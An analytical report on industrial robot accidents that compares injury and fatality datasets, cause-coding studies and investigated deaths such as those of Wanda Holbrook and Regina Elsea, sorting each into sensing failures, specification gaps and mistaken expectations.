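Ranking the Ohio injuries by cost would draw attention away from moving robots. Half of all claims cost less than about $530, while six cases of permanent total disability account for almost half of the $8.3 million total. Falls make up 11% of claims but 30% of the cost. Five falls in construction alone cost nearly $1.3 million.

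The mix of injuries also makes the 51% fall in claims harder to interpret. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed. Claims with at least eight days off work fell by 61% and claims for less serious injuries by 48%, which would fit that explanation. But standards for robot motion and guarding do little to prevent back strains, so the trend in contact injuries alone would be a better test. The researchers also couldn't calculate rates, because they lacked reliable employee numbers for some employers.

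Classifying claims by industry can also mislead. Service-sector claims rose from six in 2001 to eight in 2020, a change small enough to be chance. Of the sector's 158 claims over the whole period, 114 came from temporary employment agencies, and 98 of those involved people working in factories. The falling count of manufacturing claims therefore omits some factory workers, including some who may have had little training on the robots around them.

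Carr's slides state that traditional robots "have a good safety record" and cite the 41 deaths, but give no denominator. The robot maker Universal Robots reports that accidents per robot in Germany fell by roughly 6–7% a year, and that industrial robots were involved in 169 of 35,732 accidents with stationary machinery in 2018. The company has a commercial interest in this result, and a per-robot rate gives a robot that nobody approaches the same weight as one that people service every day.

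### What the maintenance finding means

Maintenance appears in 24 of Layne's 41 death narratives. Seventeen of these describe the type of maintenance, and in 12 of those the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In jobs like these, the robot may have stopped only because of the problem the worker has come to fix. Removing the jam or the dirt can signal it to continue, as happened with the reflector in OSHA's manual.

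Much of this pattern does not show up in the census's codes. The code for people caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning covers only 11 of the deaths, and Layne found the rest by reading the narratives.

Maintenance appears in the narratives of 8 of the 19 deaths from 1992–2004 and 16 of the 22 from 2005–2017. Some of this increase may reflect more detailed narratives, partly because the census greatly expanded the space for them in 2011. Every robot has a type, but the type appears in 10 of the earlier narratives and 20 of the later ones. Layne therefore treats the maintenance figures as lower bounds. With so few deaths, chance alone would also produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time if the true share had stayed the same.

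Lee and colleagues attribute 43% of the Korean accidents to maintenance, 46% to operation and 11% to installation or preparation. Maintenance seems to play a smaller role here than in Layne's study, but the two studies may put the same job in different categories. Layne counts clearing a jam as maintenance, while Lee and colleagues' examples of accidents during operation include removing foreign material without stopping the robot properly and taking emergency measures when it suddenly moves. Both records suggest that people are often hurt when they step in to fix, check or service something, rather than while the robot runs undisturbed.

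This doesn't show how dangerous an hour of maintenance is compared with an hour of production. Suppose a technician spends 20 minutes a day doing maintenance inside a cell while three operators work outside it for eight hours each. If half the accidents happened to the technician, maintenance would be 72 times as dangerous per hour. That ratio could be high because maintenance is done badly, or because the fence protects the operators very well. A plant with a perfect fence and no other safeguards would have all its accidents inside the cell.

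The finding does show that fences and automatic stops are not enough to protect people who work inside the cell. Layne recommends complete power shutdown and lockout/tagout during nonroutine work. Following this recommendation would prevent many of these accidents, but some faults appear only when the robot is running, so workers cannot diagnose them with the power off.

The word "maintenance" also doesn't identify the type of failure. If an arm crushes a technician who is clearing a jam, the register entry could be the same whether a scanner failed to detect the technician, the restart rule didn't account for people inside the cell, the technician thought the power was off, or the technician knowingly took the risk.

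### What the missing fields leave open

Suresh and colleagues tried to determine from the Ohio narratives whether the robot was in a cage and whether it had power. They found a cage in 150 claims and no cage in 336, but could not tell in the other 590 (54.8%). The share of claims involving a caged robot could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 69%. It is 31% among the claims they could classify, but this is a good estimate for the rest only if workers were as likely to mention a cage as to mention the lack of one.

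The robot had power in 522 claims and no power in 202. In the remaining 352 (32.7% of the total), the reviewers could not tell. Knowing whether the robot had power would not be enough to identify a mode error, since a robot that is waiting for a part and one that is moving both have power. A robot recorded as "caged" may have had a working gate switch or one that someone had bypassed, and a robot recorded as "uncaged" may still have had a light curtain or scanner.

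| What the coder needs to know | Class it mainly helps to decide | Available information |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot had power, and its mode | Mistaken expectation | Ohio: power unknown in 32.7%, mode not coded. Deaths: robot moving under its own power in 32 of 41 |
| What guarded the area | Specification gap | Ohio: caging unknown in 54.8%. Deaths: cell, cage or curtain mentioned in 10 of 41 |
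| Whether a sensor missed someone it was rated to detect | Sensing failure | Not coded in either record |
| What the program and safety settings required | All three | Not coded in either record |
| What the injured person believed | Mistaken expectation | Not coded in either record |

With only these published figures, the coding rule gives "cannot be determined" for all three classes in almost every case, including the 24 maintenance deaths. Some of the full narratives may contain more, but Layne worked with restricted files that outside researchers can't freely check. Confidentiality rules also prevented Layne from publishing 13 of the 30 known robot types, because there were too few deaths of each type.

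The missing information could bias even a careful classification of the accidents. A witness can easily describe a worker's position and task, but it may take an expert to recover a scanner's settings, so a short narrative is more likely to mention that somebody entered the cell than that a restart rule was unsafe. In the Korean data, for example, the largest group of direct causes is "access to dangerous places or parts", with 148 cases, but this doesn't explain why the person was there or why the robot moved. If coders treated such entries as proof of a mistaken expectation, they would overcount the workers' errors and undercount the designers'.

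Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, note that injury databases lack detailed information on how robot accidents happen. Layne reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots, which would largely remove the need for keyword searches. The draft revision of the coding system in the bureau's *Injuries, Illnesses, and Fatalities*, open for comment until November 2020, also covered the worker's activity and location. Such codes could make maintenance accidents easier to count, but they would not record the robot's mode or the signal that started its movement.

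Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number to injury reports. Researchers could then tell whether an arm was sold as a cobot and look up its rated speed and force. They would still need the cell's program, its safety settings and the rating of any separate scanner to work out what the machine was supposed to do.

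## Studies that code causes from accident reports

To find causes, two groups of researchers read many of the same Korean accident reports and labeled what went wrong in each one. They reached different conclusions, largely because they chose different labels.

Lee and colleagues used the Systematic Cause Analysis Technique (SCAT), a method from the risk management company Det Norske Veritas. They classed the direct cause of each accident as unsafe behaviour or an unsafe condition, then looked for its root causes. They put 237 of the 369 accidents (64%) under unsafe behaviour and 132 under unsafe conditions.

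The line between unsafe behaviour and unsafe conditions is unclear. "Random operation by others" (13 accidents) counts as behaviour, although Lee and colleagues suggest that missing safety devices and absent procedures can lead to it. The largest group of unsafe conditions, 35 cases of "maloperation", seems to cover both workers' mistakes and robots' malfunctions.

Lee and colleagues traced most root causes to the worker. They list inadequate physical capability in 335 cases, mental stress in 219 and physical stress in 80, so many accidents must have more than one of these labels. They link entry into dangerous places to haste, heavy workloads and tight deadlines. Their analysis treats these as the worker's stress, although an employer controls all three.

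Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents*, analysed 262 reports: 200 from Lee and colleagues' Korean collection, 54 from OSHA's database and 8 from a web search. They read each report line by line and could record several errors by people and robots per accident. They warn that the reports contain too little detail to explain why workers made their errors. This warning casts doubt on the 219 findings of mental stress, because three quarters of the reports came from the Korean collection. Neither group reports how often two readers of the same report chose the same label.

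### Human errors and robot errors

Guo and colleagues count only unsafe acts by frontline workers as human errors, and sort them into four groups:

- Procedure errors, such as skipping lockout/tagout, working in a live cell without adequate protection, or starting a robot without warning the people nearby.
- Intrusion errors, such as entering without permission or through a light curtain.
- Operation errors, such as pressing the wrong control on the pendant or switching the robot on by accident.
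- Situation awareness errors, such as thinking that the robot is inactive, not knowing its program, or being distracted.

Robot errors also fall into four groups. System failures include faults in the controller, sensors or gripper. Safeguarding failures include missing guards and stop functions. Operational errors are movements that differ from what people expected or programmed, such as a sudden start. Design flaws cover poor ergonomics and robots that tip over.

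The researchers then drew a network in which a line joins a human error to a robot error if both occurred in the same accident. Misjudging the robot's operational status was one of the best-connected human errors, with links to nine different robot errors. The number of links measures how varied the accidents were rather than how many there were, since a human error that occurred in 50 accidents, always with the same robot error, would have only one link.

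The thickness of a line shows how often two errors occurred together. Guo and colleagues call the pairing of inadequate lockout/tagout with a lack of human detection and protective stop functions particularly common, but they don't say in the text how many accidents involved it. In the typical case, a worker enters the cell without locking out the power, and the robot keeps working because it can't detect anyone. Often the worker has also misjudged the robot's status, especially if the arm was still when they went in.

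### What ISO standards leave out

Guo and colleagues define a robot error as a failure that originates in the robot or its connected machines and departs from ISO standards. For example, ISO requires every robot to have a protective stop function, so they coded the lack of one as a robot error. Judging failures against an external standard guards against hindsight bias.

The codes don't cover a gap in the standard itself. If a worker crawled under a 300-millimetre detection field while the standard still allowed that height, there was no robot error. The crawling would probably count as an intrusion error, and the accident would enter the network as a purely human failure. A coder might try to record the gap as a design flaw, but that category covers only ergonomics and stability.

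Guo and colleagues cite editions of the standards from 2012 and 2016, but the Korean collection begins in 2009. They may therefore have judged some robots by rules published after those robots were designed.

The definition also groups a robot whose sensor has broken with one that never had a sensor. Under the earlier coding rule, only the second points to a specification gap. The most common pair can therefore receive several codes, depending on details that a short report may omit.

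| What the report establishes, besides the missing lockout | Sensing failure | Specification gap | Mistaken expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell had no detection function, and a standard in force required one | No | Yes | Cannot be determined |
| The same, and the worker took a waiting robot for one that was switched off | No | Yes | Yes |
| The cell had no detection function, and no standard or risk assessment called for one | No | Cannot be determined without other evidence | Cannot be determined |
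| The cell had a sensor, but it missed a worker it was rated to detect | Yes | No | Cannot be determined |

If "absence" means that nobody had fitted the function, the pair is mainly a specification gap, often combined with a mistaken expectation. But Guo and colleagues note that sensor inaccuracies or control logic errors can also cause a missing emergency stop, so some cases of "absence" may be malfunctions. The missing lockout also doesn't show what the worker believed.

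*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025), a later paper from two of the same universities, has a larger sample but a similar problem. It sorts 303 reports into seven recurring patterns, and one of these, "unexpected activation", accounts for more than 60% of the accidents. That label would fit both a robot that started because a relay was faulty and one that started because a part had arrived. Sensor and signal communication errors became more frequent in the later reports, which may mean that sensing failures are increasing, or only that newer robots have more sensors that can fail.

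### Control systems and their specifications

*Out of control* (2003), a booklet by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses categories that direct attention to designers. It is about failures of industrial control systems in general, not only robots. HSE's analysts classified incidents by the stage of the system's life at which the main error arose. They covered 34 incidents, 22 of them only in summary, and listed primary and secondary causes, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*.

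Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 15 of the 34 incidents (44%). Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. FMLink concludes that about three fifths of failures are built in before operation begins, but specification, design and implementation, and installation and commissioning add up to 65%, which is closer to two thirds.

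O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, gives an example of an inadequate specification. A plant that relied on its water supply for firefighting had a low-pressure alarm so that staff could switch to another source. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up and the alarm did not sound. The instrument measured the pressure correctly, but its designers had assumed that normal pressure meant water was available.

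This is a specification gap in the sense used here, but the 44% does not estimate how common such gaps are among robot accidents. HSE wanted to raise awareness of technical causes and chose cases that showed how people could have prevented obvious defects, which favours errors that are easy to recognise on paper. Even if the 34 incidents had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%.

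HSE's stages also don't match the three classes. A change after commissioning may introduce a false assumption, which would be a specification gap, or a wiring mistake, which would be an "other fault". The true share of gaps in the sample could therefore be higher than 44%. HSE also gives each incident only one primary cause, so when a worker misunderstands a badly specified machine, the incident could be counted under specification and the misunderstanding left out.

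The incidents are also more than thirty years old, since HSE states that the incident analysis is unchanged from the first edition of 1995. HSE considers the lessons still valid despite advances in control technology. That is plausible for the lessons about specification, because a faster computer does not correct a false assumption about water pipes. The percentages are less likely to still hold, because a change in component reliability would alter the share of every other cause.

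### Older studies of robot accidents

Studies have disagreed about causes for nearly as long as there have been accident records. In *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies*, Jones (1986) reviewed the early surveys from Japan and Sweden and found their categories hard to compare.

A Japanese survey that Sugimoto published in 1977 divided 18 accidents among causes such as "erroneous robot movement during programming", "unauthorised person within work area" and "human error during installation, adjustment and repair". Jones objects that all of these could be true of one accident. The person who assigned the causes presumably chose whichever factor seemed most important. Swedish researchers later found that 60% of 29 accidents happened while an operator was correcting something on the robot or the part. Jones puts the corresponding figure in Sugimoto's survey at 17%,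 but considers the difference meaningless because the samples and categories differed.

In 1985, Sugimoto reported on a larger Japanese investigation of 350 incidents. Mechanical or electrical problems with equipment caused 81.6% of the accidents, and operator error caused 18.4%. Operator error accounted for 38.1% of unexpected movements, so the operators' share roughly doubles within the same dataset when one asks what caused the unexpected movement instead of what caused the accident.

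Jones also reprints brief descriptions of 11 accidents from a survey by Japan's Ministry of Labour. Four of them mention a robot that behaved erratically or went wrong, and two mention that the worker hadn't cut the power. In a 1978 accident, a worker was reaching for a badly machined piece on a conveyor when a limit switch tripped, and the worker died pressed against the robot. A reader could see worker error in reaching onto a live conveyor, or design error in a switch that could set the robot moving while a person was within reach. Under the coding rule, the description isn't enough to settle any of the three classes.

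*Safety of interactive robotics*, by Malm, Viitaniemi and colleagues, identified 25 severe accidents in Finnish national databases. According to a summary by Winfield and colleagues, the accidents happened between 1989 and 2006, three were fatal, and only about 20% occurred while the robot was running automatically without a disturbance. In most of them, the worker did not expect the robot's movement. The findings include operators' inattention and forgetfulness, but also inadequate safeguarding. *Safety issues related to industrial robots collaborating with humans*, which also draws on Finnish accidents, concludes that simple, common reasons for them are difficult to find. It recommends a design method with risk assessments and checklists.

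In *Une étude des accidents en automatisme*, the French researchers Dei Svaldi and Charpentier study automated equipment more broadly, using EPICEA, a national database of accident investigations. They call for better risk analysis, better protective devices and adequate information for staff, so their remedies involve both design and workers.

*Degraded situation awareness in a robotic workspace* shows how a coding frame can shape a study's results. The study searched 45 robot accidents for eight "demons", which are common ways in which people lose track of a situation, and found five of them. The two that affected operators most were a wrong mental model, which is close to a mistaken expectation, and being "out of the loop", which means having lost touch with what the automation is doing. Because all eight demons describe an operator's awareness, the results could not have included a missing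 guard.

| Source | Cases | Categories available to the coder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugimoto (1985), as told by Jones | 350 incidents | Equipment problem or operator error | Operator error 18%, equipment 82% |
| HSE | 34 incidents | Stage at which the main error entered | Specification 44%, operation and maintenance 15% |
| Lee and colleagues | 369 accidents | Unsafe behaviour or unsafe condition | Behaviour 64%, condition 36% |
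| *Degraded situation awareness in a robotic workspace* | 45 accidents | Eight ways to lose awareness | Wrong mental model and "out of the loop" have the most effect |
| Guo and colleagues | 262 accidents | Any number of human and robot errors | Missing lockout often occurs with missing detection |

Some of the variation must come from real differences between countries, periods and machines. Robots around 1980 had problems with electrical noise and faulty valves, so the high share of equipment problems in Japan may well have been accurate. But we can't separate these differences from the effect of the categories unless different teams code the same set of reports under each frame. The overlap between the Korean studies is the closest we have to such a set, and there the emphasis moved from the worker's condition to combinations of human and robot errors.

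### Worker error or design error?

The case for worker error is that many victims, as in the 148 Korean cases of access to dangerous places, were somewhere they should not have been while the robot could move. Lockout/tagout would have prevented many injuries of this kind at little cost, even in a badly designed cell. Designers can't remove every hazard, because some jobs need the power on.

Lee and colleagues examined three risk assessments from large Korean electronics manufacturers. The assessments listed 70 hazards in all, 46 of them mechanical, and none considered the operators' stress or psychology. In two of the three workplaces, operators worked within 2 metres of the robot without a barrier. Lee and colleagues want assessors to take account of pressure, fatigue and personal traits, which would mean planning for errors rather than simply disciplining careless workers.

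Those who attribute accidents to design argue mainly that human error is predictable. HSE's guidance on human failure calls it "normal and predictable" and lists interface design, time pressure and workload among the things that make it more likely. If designers can predict an error, they can't excuse an unsafe cell by blaming the person who made the error. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for accidents that were not entirely in their control.

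People also have good reasons to misjudge robots. Jones describes Sugimoto and Kawaguchi's list of seven ways a robot can come to a halt, including an emergency stop, a pause, the end of a program and a wait for another machine. There are also "apparent halts", in which the control system is holding the arm at a fixed point.

Two incidents in an article from SOE, the British Society of Operations Engineers, show why the investigator's findings matter. In one, a maintenance engineer climbed into a machine that seemed to have stopped but was only pausing in its automatic cycle. That engineer had a mistaken expectation. In the other, an engineer went through an interlocked gate, and the machine restarted because the interlock had failed. This engineer was right about how the gate was supposed to work, and the failed interlock was an "other fault" or perhaps a sensing failure. The article recommends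 a design remedy for what looks like a discipline problem. It says the best way to get people to isolate machines is to make isolation easy.

The percentages do little to settle this dispute. Lee and colleagues' 64% depends on giving each accident a single direct cause, and HSE's 44% depends on a list of stages in which workers hardly appear. It is more useful to know, as Guo and colleagues found, that a worker's error and a missing safeguard often occur in the same accident. In those accidents, either a lockout or a working detection system might have prevented the injury. Guo and colleagues also say that all robot errors can be attributed to design and management.

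None of the cause studies includes a comparison group of cells where nobody got hurt, so they can't show that missing safeguards or skipped lockouts raise the risk. In *Survey of robot safety in industry*, an older questionnaire answered by 19 companies with over 580 robots, only 20% of the robots were completely enclosed, and 60% had a limited barrier or none. If 60% of the robots in accident reports also lacked a full barrier, the reports would match the survey and provide no evidence that barriers help. Likewise, if technicians skip lockout on most jobs, it will be missing from most accidents, whether or not it matters much.

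Although the studies classify accidents differently, workers surprised by a robot's movement appear in the Finnish accidents, in Guo and colleagues' network and in the 2025 archetypes. The last two probably share many reports. These surprises are a fair argument for designing robots that show more clearly what they are about to do, but that helps only if the robot was following its program. In Sugimoto's 1985 data, 61.9% of unexpected movements came from robots and associated equipment, and a clearer status lamp would have done little to prevent a movement caused by a faulty valve. None of the later studies gives a comparable figure, which would require investigators to determine which signal started the arm in each accident.

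## Investigated accidents in fixed robot cells

Investigators have sometimes established which signal started the arm, or at least narrowed down the possibilities. Few accidents have records this detailed, so how often a cause appears in them is weak evidence of how common it is. The records also differ in strength as evidence. A NIOSH report describes what investigators found, a guilty plea shows what a company admitted, and a lawsuit complaint states what one side hopes to prove.

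### The die-casting death of 1984

In July 1984, a robot at an American die-casting company crushed an operator against a steel pole that was meant as a safety device. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) calls this the first publicly documented robot death in the United States, although Robert Williams had died at Ford five years earlier.

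The robot took each casting out of the die-casting machine, dipped it in a tank to cool and put it into a trimming press. The cycle had 27 steps and lasted about a minute. Two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate marked off the area, but they left openings of 81 centimetres at one end and 48 at the other. The pole was meant to block the arm if it moved erratically.

The operator, who had 15 years' experience, went in at about 1 p.m. while the robot was running. He had an air hose, so several colleagues thought he was clearing scrap metal off the floor. The rear end of the robot swung round and pinned him against the pole. The robot stalled but kept pushing, because it had not completed its programmed path. He died five days later.

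Three weeks before the accident, he had finished the manufacturer's one-week course, which warned operators not to enter during automatic operation. Colleagues had seen him enter this way before and had also warned him. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that his behaviour may have been the major factor.

The coding rule puts more weight on the layout. The robot was following its program, so this was not a sensing failure. The safeguards worked only if people came in through the gate, where the interlock would stop the robot. His colleagues knew before the injury that he didn't always use the gate, so the accident counts as a specification gap. The pole was another gap. It protected people from an erratic arm but created a place where an arm moving normally could crush somebody.

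The operator had a mistaken expectation if he thought the back of the robot couldn't reach him; breaking a rule doesn't by itself count as one. NIOSH writes in a safety alert that he apparently presumed the area was safe because it lay outside the arm's working zone. But he had been inside the running cell before, so he may have known about the rear end and misjudged its timing. The answer is "cannot be determined" unless a colleague or an instructor could say what he knew about the robot's full sweep.

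The company later replaced the rails with a wire fence that covered the gaps. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* states that this made unauthorised entry impossible, whereas Sanderson and colleagues write only that it made such entry more difficult. Their claim is more defensible, because one of four earlier Japanese deaths that they summarise began with a repairman climbing over a safety fence.

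### A foot in place of a box

A robot can also handle a person as if they were the part it is waiting for. The Nebraska Department of Labor's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* (1999) describes such a death at a meat-packing plant. Conveyors carried boxes of meat to a robotic platform weighing about 136 kilograms, which moved them into a rotating storage carousel. The platform waited for a signal from a light sensor near the end of the incoming conveyor, and the system registered that a box was ready when something broke the beam.

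At about 2:30 a.m. on June 8, 1999, a technician was repairing an outgoing conveyor on the upper level. The technician had switched off that conveyor but not the carousel or the platform, whose shut-off was on the level below. A 23-year-old carousel operator came up to watch and apparently stepped onto the incoming conveyor for a better view. His foot broke the beam, and the platform came down 3 to 4.5 metres onto his head.

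The sensor correctly registered that something had broken the beam, and the platform moved as designed, but the design was based on the false assumption that only a box would break the beam. An analyst who asked what else could break it would soon have thought of a person standing on the conveyor, so "specification gap" is a fair label. The accident would be a sensing failure if the sensor's specification had required it to tell boxes from other objects, but this is unlikely, because a simple light beam can't do that.

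One could reasonably argue that this was not a specification gap, because the posted procedure required the technician to lock out the carousel as well, which would also have cut power to the platform. The company taught lockout with demonstrations and a written test, and it had a record of enforcing its penalty of dismissal for violations. A designer might have felt entitled to rely on such a strict rule. But the conveyor's switch was beside the job and the carousel's was down a flight of stairs, so a designer could easily have foreseen that people would sometimes skip the carousel's. To settle the question, we would need to know how often technicians had worked there with the platform live. The department recommended spot inspections on all shifts, which could have shown this.

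The operator may have thought the whole system was off because somebody was repairing part of it, or he may have forgotten about the sensor. Standing beneath the platform fits either explanation, so the code is "cannot be determined".

After the accident, the company put a protective grate around the access to the platform. This was the only one of the department's four recommendations that didn't depend on people following a procedure.

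### Repairs that restart the machine

Clearing a fault can trigger the signal that starts a machine. In a Florida bottling plant, a temporary worker was clearing a jam in a palletizer, a machine that stacks goods on pallets. According to OSHA's findings, reported in *Recent accidents spur OSHA to launch new initiatives* (Food Engineering, 2015), he pulled out the jammed pallet and unknowingly activated a light sensor on the machine's elevator. The elevator trapped him against the conveyor and left him permanently disabled.

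Nothing in this account suggests a malfunction. The employer had allowed workers to enter the safety cage and bypass two safety sensors, which suggests a specification gap. The word "unknowingly" suggests a mistaken expectation as well, because the worker did not realise that removing the pallet would start the elevator. He survived, which may be why the record covers what he knew.

Something similar may have happened to Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator at Ajin USA, a car-parts supplier in Alabama. Portside's *Inside Alabama's Auto Jobs Boom*, a reprint of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reconstructs the minutes before her accident on June 18, 2016, partly from a video that OSHA obtained. The line stopped when a computer showed "Stud Fault" on Robot 23, where bolts often got stuck. Elsea's team called maintenance and waited several minutes, but nobody came. The team had a quota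 of 420 dashboard frames per shift and seldom made more than 350. Elsea picked up a tool and went into the screened-off area to clear the fault. The robot started and crushed her against a steel frame, and she died the next day.

The article implies that Elsea's repair restarted the robot, but the official accounts do not say this. The U.S. Department of Labor (2016) writes that the robot "restarted abruptly" after she and three co-workers had gone in to clear a sensor fault, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* gives no cause for the restart. Elsea or one of the others may have cleared the fault, somebody outside may have pressed a button, or the controller may have malfunctioned. A log of the controller's signals would help decide between these explanations.

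The evidence about how people used the cells is much better. Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout rule. According to the Justice Department, workers entered cells without lockout in front of their supervisors at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident, and supervisors did so themselves on two other occasions. Ajin knew that supervisors had not enforced the rule effectively for at least two years. If the robot was following its program when it restarted, this was a clear specification gap, because its safety depended on a lockout rule that people at the plant routinely ignored. If the controller malfunctioned, the right code is "other fault".

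Elsea had probably seen people go into stopped cells and come out unharmed, so she may have believed that a robot with a fault would stay still. Or she may have known that it could restart and accepted the risk because of the quota. OSHA found that Ajin had never given the workers their own locks or taught them how to use locks. Ajin contested this finding at the time.

The court fined Ajin $500,000, the statutory maximum, and ordered it to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate. It also put the company on probation for three years under a safety plan that includes an outside auditor, weekly inspections and anonymous reporting for employees. Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker’s death* (2023) reports that, in a separate case, a federal review commission upheld $1,072,498 of OSHA's proposed $2.5 million in fines. The measures the Justice Department lists would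 make lockout more likely, but they would not change what happens when somebody clears a fault without lockout.

Michigan State University's *Case 318* describes a death about which even less is certain. A transfer robot moved parts to and from a storage rack, and co-workers said it had problems when the rack's sensors did not detect a part. A 38-year-old technician was kneeling in front of the rack when the robot activated and its clamp pinned him against a part. Opening the gate should have shut down the cell. But when co-workers found him, the gate was closed, its key was in the interlock and the robot was in automatic mode.

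Either someone, perhaps the technician himself, closed the gate while he was inside, or he got in another way. If he then got a sensor to detect the part, the robot may have received the signal it was waiting for. All three codes are "cannot be determined". The state regulator had previously cited the company under the same lockout rule or an equivalent one, so there was already reason to doubt that its technicians would lock out the power.

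The danger in this kind of work can come when a sensor starts working again, as with the reflector in OSHA's manual. So coders should not record a sensing failure merely because a narrative mentions a faulty sensor.

### A robot from the next cell

Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died on July 7, 2015, at Ventra Ionia, a car-parts plant in Michigan. Michigan State University's *Case 404* doesn't name anyone, but its details match her death. It describes a welding line with several cells in a row. The robot in Cell 1 placed a part in a fixture in Cell 2, four robots there welded it, and the robot in Cell 3 took it out. Doors between the cells slid down to let the robots through. The program that controlled the doors was supposed to ensure that the Cell 1 and Cell 3 robots were never in Cell 2 at the same time.

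Before working in Cell 2, technicians were supposed to select maintenance mode, wait for the robot to finish its cycle and return to its home position, open the cell's own gate and apply a lock. The neighboring robots would still have power but would not run.

The robot in Cell 3 had a problem that day. Holbrook entered Cell 3 through its gate, took the robot's teach pendant with her and apparently stepped over the lowered door into Cell 2. The gate to Cell 2 stayed closed, so its interlock did not detect her entry. She was working on Cell 3's robot, which was reaching into Cell 2, when the robot from Cell 1 came in with a part and crushed her head between the part and the fixture.

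Two robots were therefore in Cell 2 together, which the door program was supposed to prevent. If the controller had wrong information about the position of Cell 3's robot, this was a sensing failure. If a programmer had made a mistake, it was an "other fault". It was a specification gap if the rule covered only automatic operation because nobody had considered what would happen while a technician was working on a robot with the pendant. To tell which it was, we would need the door program and a record of the signals it received.

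Holbrook's route raises a similar question. An analyst could have foreseen that someone would avoid the interlock by stepping over a lowered door. But under the coding rule, the accident is evidence of a specification gap only if the robot from Cell 1 was doing what its specification required.

Holbrook may have thought that the robot in Cell 1 would stay out as long as Cell 3's robot was in the way. If the door program was specified to guarantee this, her expectation was correct, even though the robot came in.

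The investigation led to one serious citation against the employer, for not using lockout. Food Manufacturing, a trade publication, reports a $7,000 fine. The victim's husband sued five other companies, including robot makers and the integrator Prodomax. Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman’s Death* reports his claim that the robot malfunctioned. According to Beasley Allen, a law firm that summarised the complaint, he alleged that the robot entered a section where it did not belong and tried to load an already occupied fixture.

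The claim that the robot did not belong there is hard to reconcile with the state's account, in which loading Cell 2 was the robot's normal job. The robot seems to have entered the right cell at the wrong time. The claim about the fixture could be important, because a robot that loads an occupied fixture either has wrong information about it or has no rule requiring it to check. But this was an early allegation. 12 News reported that the husband's lawyer was still investigating and that the company had not let him into the plant.

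The court rulings do not settle why the robot moved. Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* reports that a judge released one robot maker from the case in 2019, because none of its machines were involved, and Flex-N-Gate in 2021, because state law blocked the negligence claims. Law360's summaries call the robot "faulty" and "malfunctioning", but the state's account doesn't identify a defect. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) notes that a ruling issued the same day as the Flex-N-Gate decision treated software as a product, which courts have mostly declined to do. This could make it easier to sue the supplier of a control program, but doesn't show that the program was at fault.

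### A reset from outside

Sometimes a co-worker restarts the robot while someone is inside its enclosure. On December 2, 2024, an 18-year-old was cleaning a sensor inside a robot enclosure. The entrance sensors had stopped the robot when he went in. According to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a co-worker who didn't know he was inside then reset the robot from the control panel, and it killed him.

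As in the earlier reset button example, the sensors and the robot apparently worked, but a reset could start the robot while somebody was inside. This is enough evidence for a specification gap. Safety researchers had known about this hazard for decades. In another of the Japanese deaths that Sanderson and colleagues summarise, a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach. OSHA's *Case Study 2* warns of the same danger in cells where opening the gate turns the robots off but does not lock out their energy supply.

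The co-worker was wrong about the enclosure, not about the robot. The 18-year-old was mistaken if he expected the entrance sensors to keep the robot stopped until he left. SAFTENG's title implies that he relied on them, but the account gives no evidence of what he thought. His training records, or colleagues who knew how he usually worked, might help establish that.

### Applying the coding rule

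| Accident | Sensing failure | Specification gap | Mistaken expectation | Fact that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die casting, 1984 | No | Yes | Cannot be determined | What the operator knew about the robot's rear end |
| Meat packing, 1999 | No | Yes, but disputable | Cannot be determined | How often people worked there with the platform live |
| Holbrook, 2015 | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | The door program and the signals it received |
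| Elsea, 2016 | Cannot be determined | Yes, if the robot followed its program | Cannot be determined | The signal that restarted the robot |
| Michigan storage rack | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Who closed the gate, and what the part sensor registered |
| Florida palletizer | No | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Robot enclosure, 2024 | No | Yes | Cannot be determined | What the 18-year-old expected of the entrance sensors |

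The pattern in the table partly reflects the evidence investigators can collect. They can still inspect a gap in a fence a month after an accident, but they can't ask a worker who died what they expected. In all six deaths, mistaken expectation is coded as "cannot be determined". Such expectations were not necessarily rare, and studies of nonfatal accidents are a better place to look for them.

The citations are also a poor guide to causes. Regulators cited the employers of Holbrook, Elsea and the Michigan weld technician for breaking existing lockout rules. Lockout would probably have saved all three, but its absence does not explain why the machines moved.

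Sanderson and colleagues compared the 1984 death with the four in Japan and thought the similarities might predict later deaths. They noted that the victims were experienced and trained, and had gone in to correct a problem. The machines had struck them from behind and pushed them against other equipment. Later accidents fit this last pattern, since Elsea, Holbrook and the technicians or operators at the storage rack and the meat-packing plant were all caught against a frame, fixture, rack or conveyor. They do not fit the pattern of experience, since Elsea had worked at her plant for a few months and the carousel operator for about two months, and the worker who died in 2024 was 18.

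### Four recurring mechanisms

Machines in these accidents often started because of a condition in the production process, such as an object in a light beam. These conditions may not include any check for people, which can lead to harm.

| Mechanism | Clearest example | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes a waiting machine for one that is off | Meat-packing plant, possibly | The platform was waiting, but the operator's belief is a guess |
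| A repair triggers the restart | Florida palletizer | OSHA finding |
| A machine moves across a zone boundary | Holbrook | State investigators' account, with the reason unknown |
| A machine handles a person as a workpiece | Meat-packing plant | State investigators' account |

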